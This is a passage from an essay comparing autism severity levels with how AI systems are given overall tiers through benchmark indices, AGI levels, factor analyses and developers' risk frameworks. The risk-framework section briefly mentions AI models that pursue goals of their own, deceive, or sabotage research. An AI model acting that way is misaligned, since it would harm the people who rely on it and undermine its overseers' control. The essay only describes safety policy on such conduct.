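Outside the clinic, the two ratings turned into a new overall label. The Autism Speaks page, for example, reproduces the manual's text accurately, with separate descriptions for social communication and for repetitive behaviour, but arranges them under the headings "Level 1 autism", "Level 2 autism" and "Level 3 autism". A parent reading those headings will reasonably expect a child to have one of three kinds of autism. Maya, at Level 1 in one area and Level 2 in the other, doesn't fit under any of the three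 headings.

The charity's headings are an understandable shortcut, since families want to know where their child stands, and "Level 1" is quicker than "Level 1 for social communication and Level 2 for restricted, repetitive behaviour". Lord makes the same point about the manual's other additions, such as "with or without accompanying intellectual impairment". "Nobody uses those," she told The Transmitter, because long phrases aren't practical. A single level is still one number for the whole person, but it is better than "high-functioning" and "low-functioning" in two ways: three grades give slightly more detail, and the official wording refers to support instead of hiding an IQ threshold.

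Institutions have a further reason to want a single number, because they have to make yes-or-no decisions. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for disabled people, shows how this works. Kapp and Ne'eman wrote in 2020 that the scheme usually treated Level 1 as disqualifying. The scheme's rules are milder than that. In NDIA's *Applying to the NDIS* (2026), the agency that runs the scheme sets out two lists of conditions:

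- List A contains conditions that are likely to meet the disability requirements. It includes autism with a severity of Level 2 or Level 3.
- List B contains conditions that are likely to be permanent but whose effects vary. It includes autism that doesn't meet the List A criterion, so it covers people at Level 1.

An applicant on List B must show substantially reduced capacity in at least one of six activities: communicating, socialising, learning, moving around, self-care and self-management. An older NDIA notice, *NDIS and access requirements for Autism*, described List A as guaranteeing "automatic access" and stressed that people on List B could still qualify with further evidence. In effect, applicants with a higher level get into the scheme faster, while those at Level 1 face more paperwork and less certainty.

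This seems to conflict with the manual's warning, which was specifically about eligibility. It also gives clinicians a reason to choose Level 2 for a child on the border between Level 1 and Level 2, since they know how the higher rating would help the family. If that happens often, the levels will become less accurate for everyone.

List A doesn't specify a domain, and nobody has written down a rule for combining the two ratings. The agency could therefore accept Maya because of her Level 2 for repetitive behaviour, but if a clinician wrote "Level 1" on her form as an overall impression, she would take the slower route.

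The slower route is closer to what premise 2 recommends. It assesses six areas of daily life, and a serious difficulty in any one of them is enough to qualify, so a strength elsewhere can't cancel it out. The severity level allows people to skip that assessment. This saves time for the agency and for applicants whose needs are obvious, but it replaces a detailed rating with a rough one.

The arrangement may not last. The Australian Parliament passed a law on 19 August 2026 that will change who can enter the scheme, according to the NDIS's *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026). The government has projected how many participants will be affected by eligibility changes based on "substantially reduced functional capacity", a phrase from the description of the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 27-3533 IR* (2026). These changes could make the severity level less important,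 although the agency's guideline of 26 August still contained both lists. A separate programme, Thriving Kids, began on 1 October as part of a plan to move tens of thousands of disabled children off the NDIS. Advocates still had unanswered questions about it, according to The Queenslander's *Advocates search for answers as autism support begins* (2026).

Premise 2 is mostly wrong as a claim about what the DSM-5 achieved. Clinicians often skipped the ratings or merged them, and the ratings followed IQ more closely than they should have. However, Kapp and Ne'eman cite research suggesting that the "need for support" wording drew some attention towards adaptive behaviour, which they welcome. Nobody seems to have run the most useful test, which would be to give teachers or officials either a label or a pair of ratings and see which group makes better predictions about the person.

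Separate ratings may still work. The levels had no scoring method and left out daily living skills, but both faults can be fixed. Lord advised clinicians to use other tools as well, such as the Vineland, which has neither fault. Readers' tendency to combine the two ratings into one is harder to fix, because better measurement doesn't prevent it.

### The dispute over "profound autism"

Some families think the DSM-5 distinguishes too little between autistic people. The National Council on Severe Autism, an American advocacy group, argued this in *NCSA Calls for Categorical Recognition of Severe Autism in the DSM* (2021). The same diagnosis, it objects, covers a brilliant fictional surgeon in a television drama and an adult who doesn't speak and needs constant supervision to avoid serious injury. The group calls the three levels a step in the right direction but says clinicians seldom use them.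 It also argues that severe autism differs in kind, so a higher number on the same scale can't describe it.

The council blames the single diagnosis for a lack of suitable services, for media coverage dominated by people with milder difficulties, and for research that leaves out those with the greatest needs. It proposes a separate diagnosis for people with a combination of severe communication difficulties, cognitive impairment, trouble with basic living skills, sensory problems and harmful or repetitive behaviour. Young children would keep the broad diagnosis because it is hard to predict how they will develop. Clinicians would choose a more specific one by late childhood and could give severity levels within it.

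The council's complaint about the levels has reasonable support. Even in 2020, most of the records Russell and colleagues examined came from sites where levels were often missing, and a reader can learn little about an adult who can never be left alone from a number with no domain attached. The council's claim about a difference in kind is more doubtful, since the features it lists all come in degrees and don't always occur together.

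The *Lancet* commission's term "profound autism", also from 2021, was a more modest proposal. ASAN noted in its reply to the commission that the term was an "administrative classification" and not a new diagnosis, but still rejected it, in a passage quoted in Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *"Profound autism" label is profoundly useless* (2026). Its main objection was that the commission had conflated needing constant support with having an IQ of 50 or below or being unable to speak. Some autistic people who speak well or have higher IQs need support day and night, and some who communicate through a device live independently. ASAN added that IQ tests are unreliable for autistic people, especially those who don't speak.

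This objection exposes a weakness in the commission's definition, which improves on an IQ threshold only if whoever applies the term checks what care each person needs. An IQ score or a note that someone is "nonverbal" is much easier to find in a file. A research team that relied on those records to recruit participants would again be sorting people by test score, with a cutoff of 50 instead of 70.

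Emily Willingham, who wrote the 2026 article, also worries about the label's effect on research. The Autism Science Foundation, whose founder served on the *Lancet* commission, had invited proposals for studies of profound autism. Its call covered molecular mechanisms, medical and genetic treatments, co-occurring conditions and the difficulty of recruiting participants, but didn't mention quality of life. Willingham fears that people given the label will get medical research and little else. This is a fair criticism of one funder's priorities, but it doesn't show that the term caused them. Without such a term, it may be harder to notice that studies are leaving these people out.

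Willingham also cites a genetic study that sorted autistic people into four subtypes, none of which matched "profound autism". The features that supporters group under the term were split between two of the subtypes. Willingham acknowledges that the study had important limitations. The finding counts mainly against the council's claim that severe autism is a distinct kind of condition. An administrative category for people who need care 24 hours a day can be useful even if their difficulties have many causes, just as an intensive care unit is useful even though its patients have different diseases.

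The World Health Organization's current disease manual, the ICD-11, instead divides autism into five subcategories by intellectual and functional language ability. The 2024 study mentioned above tested this scheme on 56 young autistic children and concluded that a division by IQ and language could be informative, but that the ICD-11's cutoffs may be in the wrong places. The scheme probably needs to separate children with borderline intellectual ability from those with average ability. With so few children, this is only a first indication. More generally, the researchers recommended using categories alongside continuous measures.

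The DSM is unlikely to settle the matter soon. In 2023 Michael First, a psychiatrist who worked as an editorial consultant on the DSM-5, told The Transmitter that there were "no plans" for a sixth edition. The APA now accepts online proposals for changes, and a small committee reviews them one at a time.

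## How AI systems are given one overall tier

AI evaluators generally publish their rule for assigning an overall tier, so anyone can work out what the tier preserves and what it loses. Nobody has written down how a clinician or an agency should combine an autistic person's two severity levels into one. Overall tiers for AI systems come in three main kinds. An index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. A level of generality describes how well a system performs compared with people across most kinds of intellectual work. A risk tier describes how dangerous a system could be, and a developer whose system reaches a higher tier has to add safeguards.

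### How testers build an index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine benchmarks in four categories, each worth 25%:

| Category | Benchmarks and weights | What the tasks involve |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% | Long business projects, workflows across office apps, questions about long documents |
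| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% | Changes to open-source software, tasks done by typing commands |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% | Research workflows, physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% | Factual recall, hard questions of knowledge and reasoning |

Artificial Analysis puts every result on a common scale, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the products. Most results are already percentages, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, the kind used for chess players, mostly from head-to-head comparisons of the models' work. The company subtracts 500 from this rating and divides by 2,000. A model rated 1700 therefore gets 60% of the available credit, which adds 9 points to its index score. Another 100 Elo points would add only 0.75 points.

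The weights reflect Artificial Analysis's judgement about what matters, and the company changes them. In June 2026, GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, had the largest weight, at 20% (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but the index no longer includes it.

Such changes can alter how two models compare. At release, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performed similarly overall to the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a summary in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. In September, after revising the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra 4 points ahead.

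The index consists mainly of English text tasks, and Artificial Analysis reports speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately. A clinic that needed a model to work in Swahili and chose one by overall rank would be judging it mainly on English results. The company warns that the index "may not apply directly to every use case", though it considers the index more useful for comparing language models than any other metric.

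Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index to solve another problem. Models soon score close to 100% on a benchmark and testers move on to harder ones, so an old model and a new one may have no test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their method assumes that each model $m$ has a single capability, $C_m$, and that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty, $D_b$, and a slope, $\alpha_b$:

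$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the scores.

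The units are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues fixed one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. They estimated GPT-5's capability at 2.65, which implies a WinoGrande score of $\sigma(2.65)$, or about 93%. Claude 2.0's estimate of 1.40 implies a score of about 80%. A model without a WinoGrande score can still get an estimate if it has results on at least four of the benchmarks.

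Nobody sets the weights by hand in this method, but the choice of benchmarks still affects the capability estimate. If most of them tested mathematics, the estimate would depend more on mathematical ability.

Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully capture a model's capabilities and say they chose it for simplicity. Some of what the number misses shows up as gaps between predicted and actual scores. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

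Some questions, though, need a single scale. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures how outdated the models in academic studies were, using Epoch's published index, which is scaled so that GPT-5 scores 150. Across 12,668 papers, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best publicly available model at the time. A researcher could hardly calculate that gap from thousands of separate profiles, many of which share no benchmark.

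### Overall rank and rank in one domain

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the Intelligence Index on 28 October 2026, with 59 points. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it led on four of the nine benchmarks, and those four carry 45% of the weight. Claude Opus 5.5 beat it at coding, by 62 to 59 on Artificial Analysis' separate Coding Agent Index. On AA-Briefcase, Carbon scored 1609 and trailed several models, including the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 1678. Under the formula above, that gap lowers Carbon's Intelligence Index score by about half a point, which it could easily make up on other benchmarks.

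Three weeks later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which came third overall with 61 points, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports a different order for coding, with Neon scoring 59 on the Coding Agent Index and Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each scoring 58. A one-point lead means little, and Artificial Analysis describes the three as in line with each other. But Neon cost $6.86 per task and Fable 5.2 cost $15.47, so a software firm that bought Fable 5.2 because it ranked first overall would have paid more than twice as much for coding that was no better.

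The same model can also have different strengths at different settings. Neon has four effort levels, which control how much work it puts into an answer, and its 61 points came from the highest. On GDP.pdf, the long-document benchmark, it scored 28.0% at that level but 33.4% at the level below. A law firm that wanted a model to read contracts might do better with the setting that ranks lower overall.

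Two models can tie while differing in a way many users would care about. On 30 September Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A month later Artificial Analysis gave their hallucination rates as 4% and 50%. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, this rate is the share it answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The difference might decide which model someone chooses if they can't check the answers, but it is worth only 2.3 points in the present index, because avoiding hallucination has a weight of 5%.

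The hallucination rates come from a newer version of the test than the one used when the two models tied in September. After a major revision of the index in October, the company scored Argon at about 50 and GPT-6 Astra at about 57.

Ratings for a single domain can shift in the same way. Between the Carbon and Neon articles, Opus 5.5 fell from 62 to 58 on the Coding Agent Index and Carbon fell from 59 to 55. Both dropped four points, most likely because the test became harder. A buyer who followed only the coding scores would still have needed to know which version of the index they came from.

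An average can also hide a weak category in a model outside the top ranks. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, breaks the index down by category. Mistral Large 4 averages 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Some of the spread may reflect harder science tests, but a laboratory should look at the science score before the overall average.

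### Levels of generality

Index points don't show how a system compares with people. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, proposed a scale that does. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The scale has five levels above "no AI":

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
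- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: at least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults
- Virtuoso: at least as good as the top 1%
- Superhuman: better than everyone

The paper rates narrow systems, such as chess programs, separately from general ones. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. The ChatGPT of 2023 was competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks, so the paper placed it at "emerging."

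Under this rule, a few spectacular results can't raise a system's tier. A model that could prove a famous conjecture would stay in the same tier if it remained mediocre at most other tasks. But the tier also hides failures, since a system could be "expert" at 60% of tasks and hopeless at the rest. And "most tasks" has no exact meaning until people agree on a list. The paper acknowledged that an unambiguous classification would need a standard benchmark.

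### Two systems with the same average

Suppose a tester rates two invented systems from 1 (very poor) to 5 (better than nearly all specialists) in five domains:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5 | 3 |
| Coding | 4 | 3 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 4 |
| Writing | 3 | 3 |
| Operating office software | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Highest | 5 | 4 |
| Lowest | 1 | 3 |
| Level reached in most domains | 4 | 3 |

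Systems A and B have the same average score. A ranks higher if the tier is based on the highest score or on the level reached in most domains, and B ranks higher if it is based on the lowest score. Each of these rules is correct arithmetic, so the choice among them has to depend on the decision the tier will be used for.

A biosecurity team that wants to know whether either system could help someone make a weapon needs to look at A's 5 in biology. A's 1 for office software doesn't reduce the concern, because a person can do the office work. The team should take the highest score only across hazardous domains, because B's highest score overall, a 4 in mathematics and office software, would overstate its ability in biology, where it scores 3.

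A system's highest score can overstate the danger when a harm requires several abilities and no person makes up for the system's weaknesses. To carry out a cyberattack alone, a system might need to be good at both coding and operating other people's software. System A scores 4 for coding and 1 for operating software, so the 1 is a better guide to the danger of such an attack.

The lowest score suits a company that plans to leave a system working unattended on a job that draws on all five domains. To see why, suppose that a score of 1 means the system completes its part of the job 20% of the time, 3 means 90%, 4 means 95% and 5 means 99%. If failures are independent, the chance of finishing the whole job is the product of the five figures:

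$$\text{A: } 0.99 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.20 \approx 0.16$$

$$\text{B: } 0.90 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 0.66$$

B is about four times as likely to finish. Whether or not failures are independent, the chance of completing every part can't exceed the chance of completing the hardest one, so no amount of skill in biology could raise A's chance above 20%. Even the lowest score can overstate the chance of finishing, since B manages each part at least 90% of the time but finishes the whole job only 66% of the time. If the job doesn't involve office software, though, the company should leave out A's score of 1.

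An average makes sense when the work is a mixture of separate tasks, a person checks the results, and success on one task can make up for failure on another. The weights should then match each task's share of the work. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes such indexes for individual professions, with weights that reflect how often each ability comes up in the work. In finance and accounting, for instance, multi-step knowledge work that uses tools counts for 30%.

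Averaging levels also treats every step on the scale as equal. Going from 1 to 2 might make a useless system useful, while going from 4 to 5 might take it from one expert's ability to that of a world-class team. If the tester numbered the top level 7 instead of 5, A's average would rise to 3.8 and the tie would disappear, although neither system had changed.

### Risk tiers for whole models

OpenAI once gave each model an overall risk score equal to its highest rating in any category. Its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would release a model only if its overall score with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

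In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o as medium risk overall because of persuasion alone, though the other three ratings were low. Letting the highest rating set the overall one was cautious, but the overall rating didn't show which danger it reflected, so someone who heard only "medium risk" might reasonably have worried about weapons.

OpenAI's April 2025 version dropped the overall score and the low and medium ratings. The company now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and decides whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" threshold in each. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses the three categories in separate chapters.

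According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol are both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra is High for self-improvement. If OpenAI still published each model's highest rating as its overall score, both would be "Critical" and the score would hide this difference.

Google DeepMind also sets its thresholds by domain. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, defines "Critical Capability Levels" for areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and doesn't combine them into one level for the whole model.

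Anthropic began with tiers for whole models and gradually gave them up. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), an "AI Safety Level" (ASL) could describe either a model or the precautions around it. In October 2024, the company restricted the term to groups of safeguards. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) says this change let the company match safeguards to specific capabilities "rather than broad model categories".

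The policy then set separate thresholds for different capabilities. A model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make weapons of mass destruction needed ASL-3 protection against both misuse and theft. One that could do the whole job of an entry-level AI researcher needed the ASL-3 protection against theft, plus a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Calling both "ASL-3 models" would have hidden these different requirements.

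In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It wrote that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might pass a high threshold for AI research but not a lower one for biology, so it may not make sense to assign the whole model a single level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, has four thresholds, each with its own precautions: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The policy keeps ASLs only as names for the precautions Anthropic already takes. Anthropic considers fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models and wants developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low.

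The threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity to pursue goals and deceive. The same model could therefore meet the threshold inside an AI company but not in a homework app. A rating of the model alone, whether overall or per domain, could not determine whether it meets the threshold.

These changes are good evidence that whole-model tiers were too coarse for choosing safeguards, but weaker evidence for premise 3, that such tiers lead evaluators to false conclusions. Anthropic's reasons were about fitting precautions to risks, and a company can find a tier impractical even if nobody misunderstood it.

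### The case for a tier as a trigger

Unlike detailed profiles, thresholds and tiers can commit a company to act. A developer that decides in advance what it will do at a given level has less room to talk itself out of a precaution when a launch is close, whereas a profile with no action attached leaves the decision until then. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

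Some safeguards also have to cover the whole model. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, gets all of its abilities, so a company can't secure its biology knowledge separately from its coding skills. In the 2025 policy, the lower weapons threshold required ASL-3 security, while dramatic acceleration of AI progress required at least ASL-4. A model past both thresholds would have needed the stricter security for all its abilities. Filters on what users ask can be more selective, because a company can block questions about pathogens without blocking questions about bookkeeping. A single level for the whole model is therefore reasonable for security, as long as it is based on the strictest requirement rather than an average.

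An overall measure is still useful under Anthropic's newer policy. The company will treat the threshold for automated research as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace at which AI's aggregate capabilities advance, and if automation is a plausible cause. Judging this requires some way of adding capabilities together. Ho and colleagues list detecting such accelerations among the uses of their method.

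A threshold works only if someone can tell when a model has reached it, and splitting capabilities into domains doesn't guarantee that. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, in effect taking a precaution without waiting for the model to reach the threshold.

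Giving up fixed levels also makes it harder for outsiders to judge a company's safety measures. They can check whether a company has put each control on a list in place, but a general argument for safety needs an expert to judge it. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

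## When a single number is a fair summary

Systems A and B, which have the same average but very different abilities, are invented examples. If real models ranked in the same order on every skill, from coding to biology to writing, every aggregation rule would also rank them in that order, and the choice of rule would hardly matter. Real models come closer to this than the contrasts described so far might suggest.

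Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both, and found a median correlation of 0.73. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 would mean that one ranking doesn't help predict the other. Whether the two benchmarks covered the same subject made surprisingly little difference, with a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

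For comparison, IQ and daily skills correlated at 0.38 to 0.53 in Tillmann and colleagues' study. A tier based on benchmarks therefore seems to predict a model's rank on other benchmarks better than an IQ threshold predicted a person's daily skills. This difference between the two kinds of label counts against premise 3.

### How much one dimension captures

Principal component analysis measures how well one number can stand in for a table of test scores. The analyst first puts the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's mean from its scores and dividing by its standard deviation, then finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. This sum is the first component, and its share of the variance is the fraction of the differences in the table that it accounts for.

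The share depends on how strongly the tests correlate and on how many there are. If there are $K$ tests and every pair has the same positive correlation $r$, then

$$\text{share of the first component} = \frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

The first component carries about 75% of the variance of twelve tests that all correlate at 0.73, but 8% if the tests are unrelated, because each test then accounts for a twelfth of the variance. The share is larger when there are fewer tests. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 54% for twelve tests and 75% for two.

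*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) was the first large study of this kind for language models. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 remained. The models' scores on twelve tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics showed a strong general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

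More recent studies report larger shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores that Artificial Analysis had published for 156 models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of the same company's leaderboard. Each of Zhu's 96 cases is one model at one effort setting, so some models appear more than once.

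| Study | Sample | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | about 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |

These studies used slightly different methods, and Krakauer's 90% is partly due to having only five tests, but the shares are still high. Ilić and Gignac note that in people, the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in a typical set of cognitive tests. By this measure, a single number summarises differences between AI models better than it does differences between people.

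Ilić and Gignac argue that a reliable general factor would justify calculating overall scores for AI systems. Zhu's results extend the argument to paid work. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate professional or multi-step tasks, and they correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another. They also didn't form a separate factor, as they might have if they measured something that exam questions miss.

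An overall score can also predict results outside the set of tests it comes from. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with models' time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time the task takes people. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. A few benchmarks did better than the overall estimate, but each had data for at most 13 models. The overall estimate probably predicts better than most benchmarks because combining many of them partly cancels out their individual errors and quirks.

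### Who and what is in the sample

A general factor can look strong because the sample mixes models that nobody would choose between. Suppose two old models score (20, 30) and (30, 20) on a pair of tests, and two new ones score (70, 80) and (80, 70). Within each generation, the model that is better at one test is worse at the other. Across all four models, however, the correlation between the tests is 0.92, and the first principal component explains 96% of the variance. That component separates the generations, but both new models average 75, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between them.

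Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations. For example, time horizon results cover models released from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

To remove the effect of release date, Krakauer subtracted the score expected from each model's date, and the first component's share of the variance on five tests fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment but used a different statistic, the first factor's share of the variance the tests have in common. It fell by 14.9 points from 74.5%, just short of the 15-point drop Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a large effect. Model size can have the same influence as release date. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor on a leaderboard of openly available models looked like a proxy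 for model size. According to Zhu, adjusting for size in that data lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

The general factor gets smaller in all these analyses but doesn't disappear. The removed part reflects a real difference, since newer models are better at most things, and that matters to someone deciding whether to replace a two-year-old model. The adjusted figures are more relevant to someone comparing models released around the same time.

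Krakauer also looked at each period separately, using four tests of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and short programming tasks.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

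Krakauer argues that every ability improved together until early 2024 because AI companies all took the same approach, training larger models on more data. Then the companies began to specialise, and reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and they improved more at hard mathematics and science than at recalling facts.

The story is plausible, but the last figure rests on four models. The usual check for whether a second factor is real can't be run with four models and four tests, and Krakauer describes the second factor as only suggestive. Leading models were also close to full marks on some of the older tests by then, and correlations weaken when scores are nearly the same, whether or not abilities have become less related. Zhu's share of 79%, from a much larger sample two years later, makes it unlikely that the general factor has disappeared,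 although that sample covers a wider range of models than any of Krakauer's periods.

The choice of tests matters as much as the choice of models. In Krakauer's data, the programming test had almost no correlation (0.04) with a harder version of the general knowledge test, so including that pair would weaken the general factor. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their method without adding any information about the models. Their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Ten benchmarks that all consist of difficult written questions will yield a strong general factor, but it may only measure how well models answer difficult written questions.

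The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, ethical judgement and graduate-level reasoning. They kept any factor that accounted for more variance than a single test, and aimed to cover 85% of the total. Haznitrama and colleagues found one factor using a stricter rule called parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than those found in random data of the same size. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the same rule allowed up to three factors in another dataset, although the first accounted for almost 70% of the variance.

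Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the only correct number. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes disagreements over the number partly to the tests, because scores can show how abilities are structured only if the tests cover most of the relevant ones. Psychologists needed decades to assemble such a set of tests for people.

### What Epoch's index leaves out

Epoch AI compares its Capabilities Index to an IQ test and says it is meant to capture a broad ability useful for many tasks. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. The index also contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so to rate models on cybersecurity, Epoch had to add 34 more and calculate a separate index, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. A security team that relied on the general index would have been judging models' cybersecurity skills mostly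 by their other abilities.

Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering show differences that its general index averages out. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models tend to score higher on software, and lower on mathematics, than their general scores would predict. Some of these gaps are small. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics score was within one point of the general score, on a scale where 20 points separate GPT-5 from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

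Epoch AI's earlier *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found the same pattern. The first component captured about half the variance, less than in the studies above, probably in part because the benchmarks were more varied. A second component gave high scores to models good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five models on this component were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness". The second component was only borderline significant, and the remaining ones were consistent with noise.

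The article gives two possible reasons why one dimension captures so much. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

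If AI abilities improve together because they share a deep cause, an overall score is a reasonable basis for guessing at an untested ability. If they improve together only because developers work on many of them at once, the guess is safe only for abilities that developers have worked on, which may not include an unusual task such as reading a particular clinic's handwritten charts. High correlations between published benchmarks can't settle which explanation is right, because developers know which benchmarks people watch and may have worked on all of them.

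### One factor and an uneven profile

Even a perfect general factor wouldn't mean that models are about equally good at everything. Suppose three models take two tests on which people average 50:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60 | 20 |
| Model Q | 75 | 30 |
| Model R | 90 | 40 |
| Average person | 50 | 50 |

The correlation between the tests is 1, so the first component explains all of the variance. One number ranks the three models correctly on both tests. Yet every model is better than the average person at Test 1 and worse at Test 2.

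This is possible because of how the general factor is calculated. To put the tests on a common scale, the analyst subtracts the average model's score, which is 75 on Test 1 and 30 on Test 2. P is then equally far below the model average on both tests, and R is equally far above it. The calculation doesn't use the human average of 50. Epoch AI notes the same limit in its indices, which reflect how hard tasks are for AI systems, not for people.

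Progress along a single factor can make a profile more uneven. P scores 40 points higher on Test 1 than on Test 2, and for R the gap is 50 points. People average the same on both tests, so R's profile is less like theirs than P's is, even though R is better at everything.

Studies that report a large general factor don't count against jaggedness, because the factor describes how models differ from one another, while jaggedness describes how a model differs from people. Haznitrama and colleagues found both in a single study. Besides analyzing 156 models, they gave ten models three tests that psychologists use with people: completing a visual pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens without rechecking empty ones, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The models' average results on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on eleven standard benchmarks, which is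 clear evidence of a general factor.

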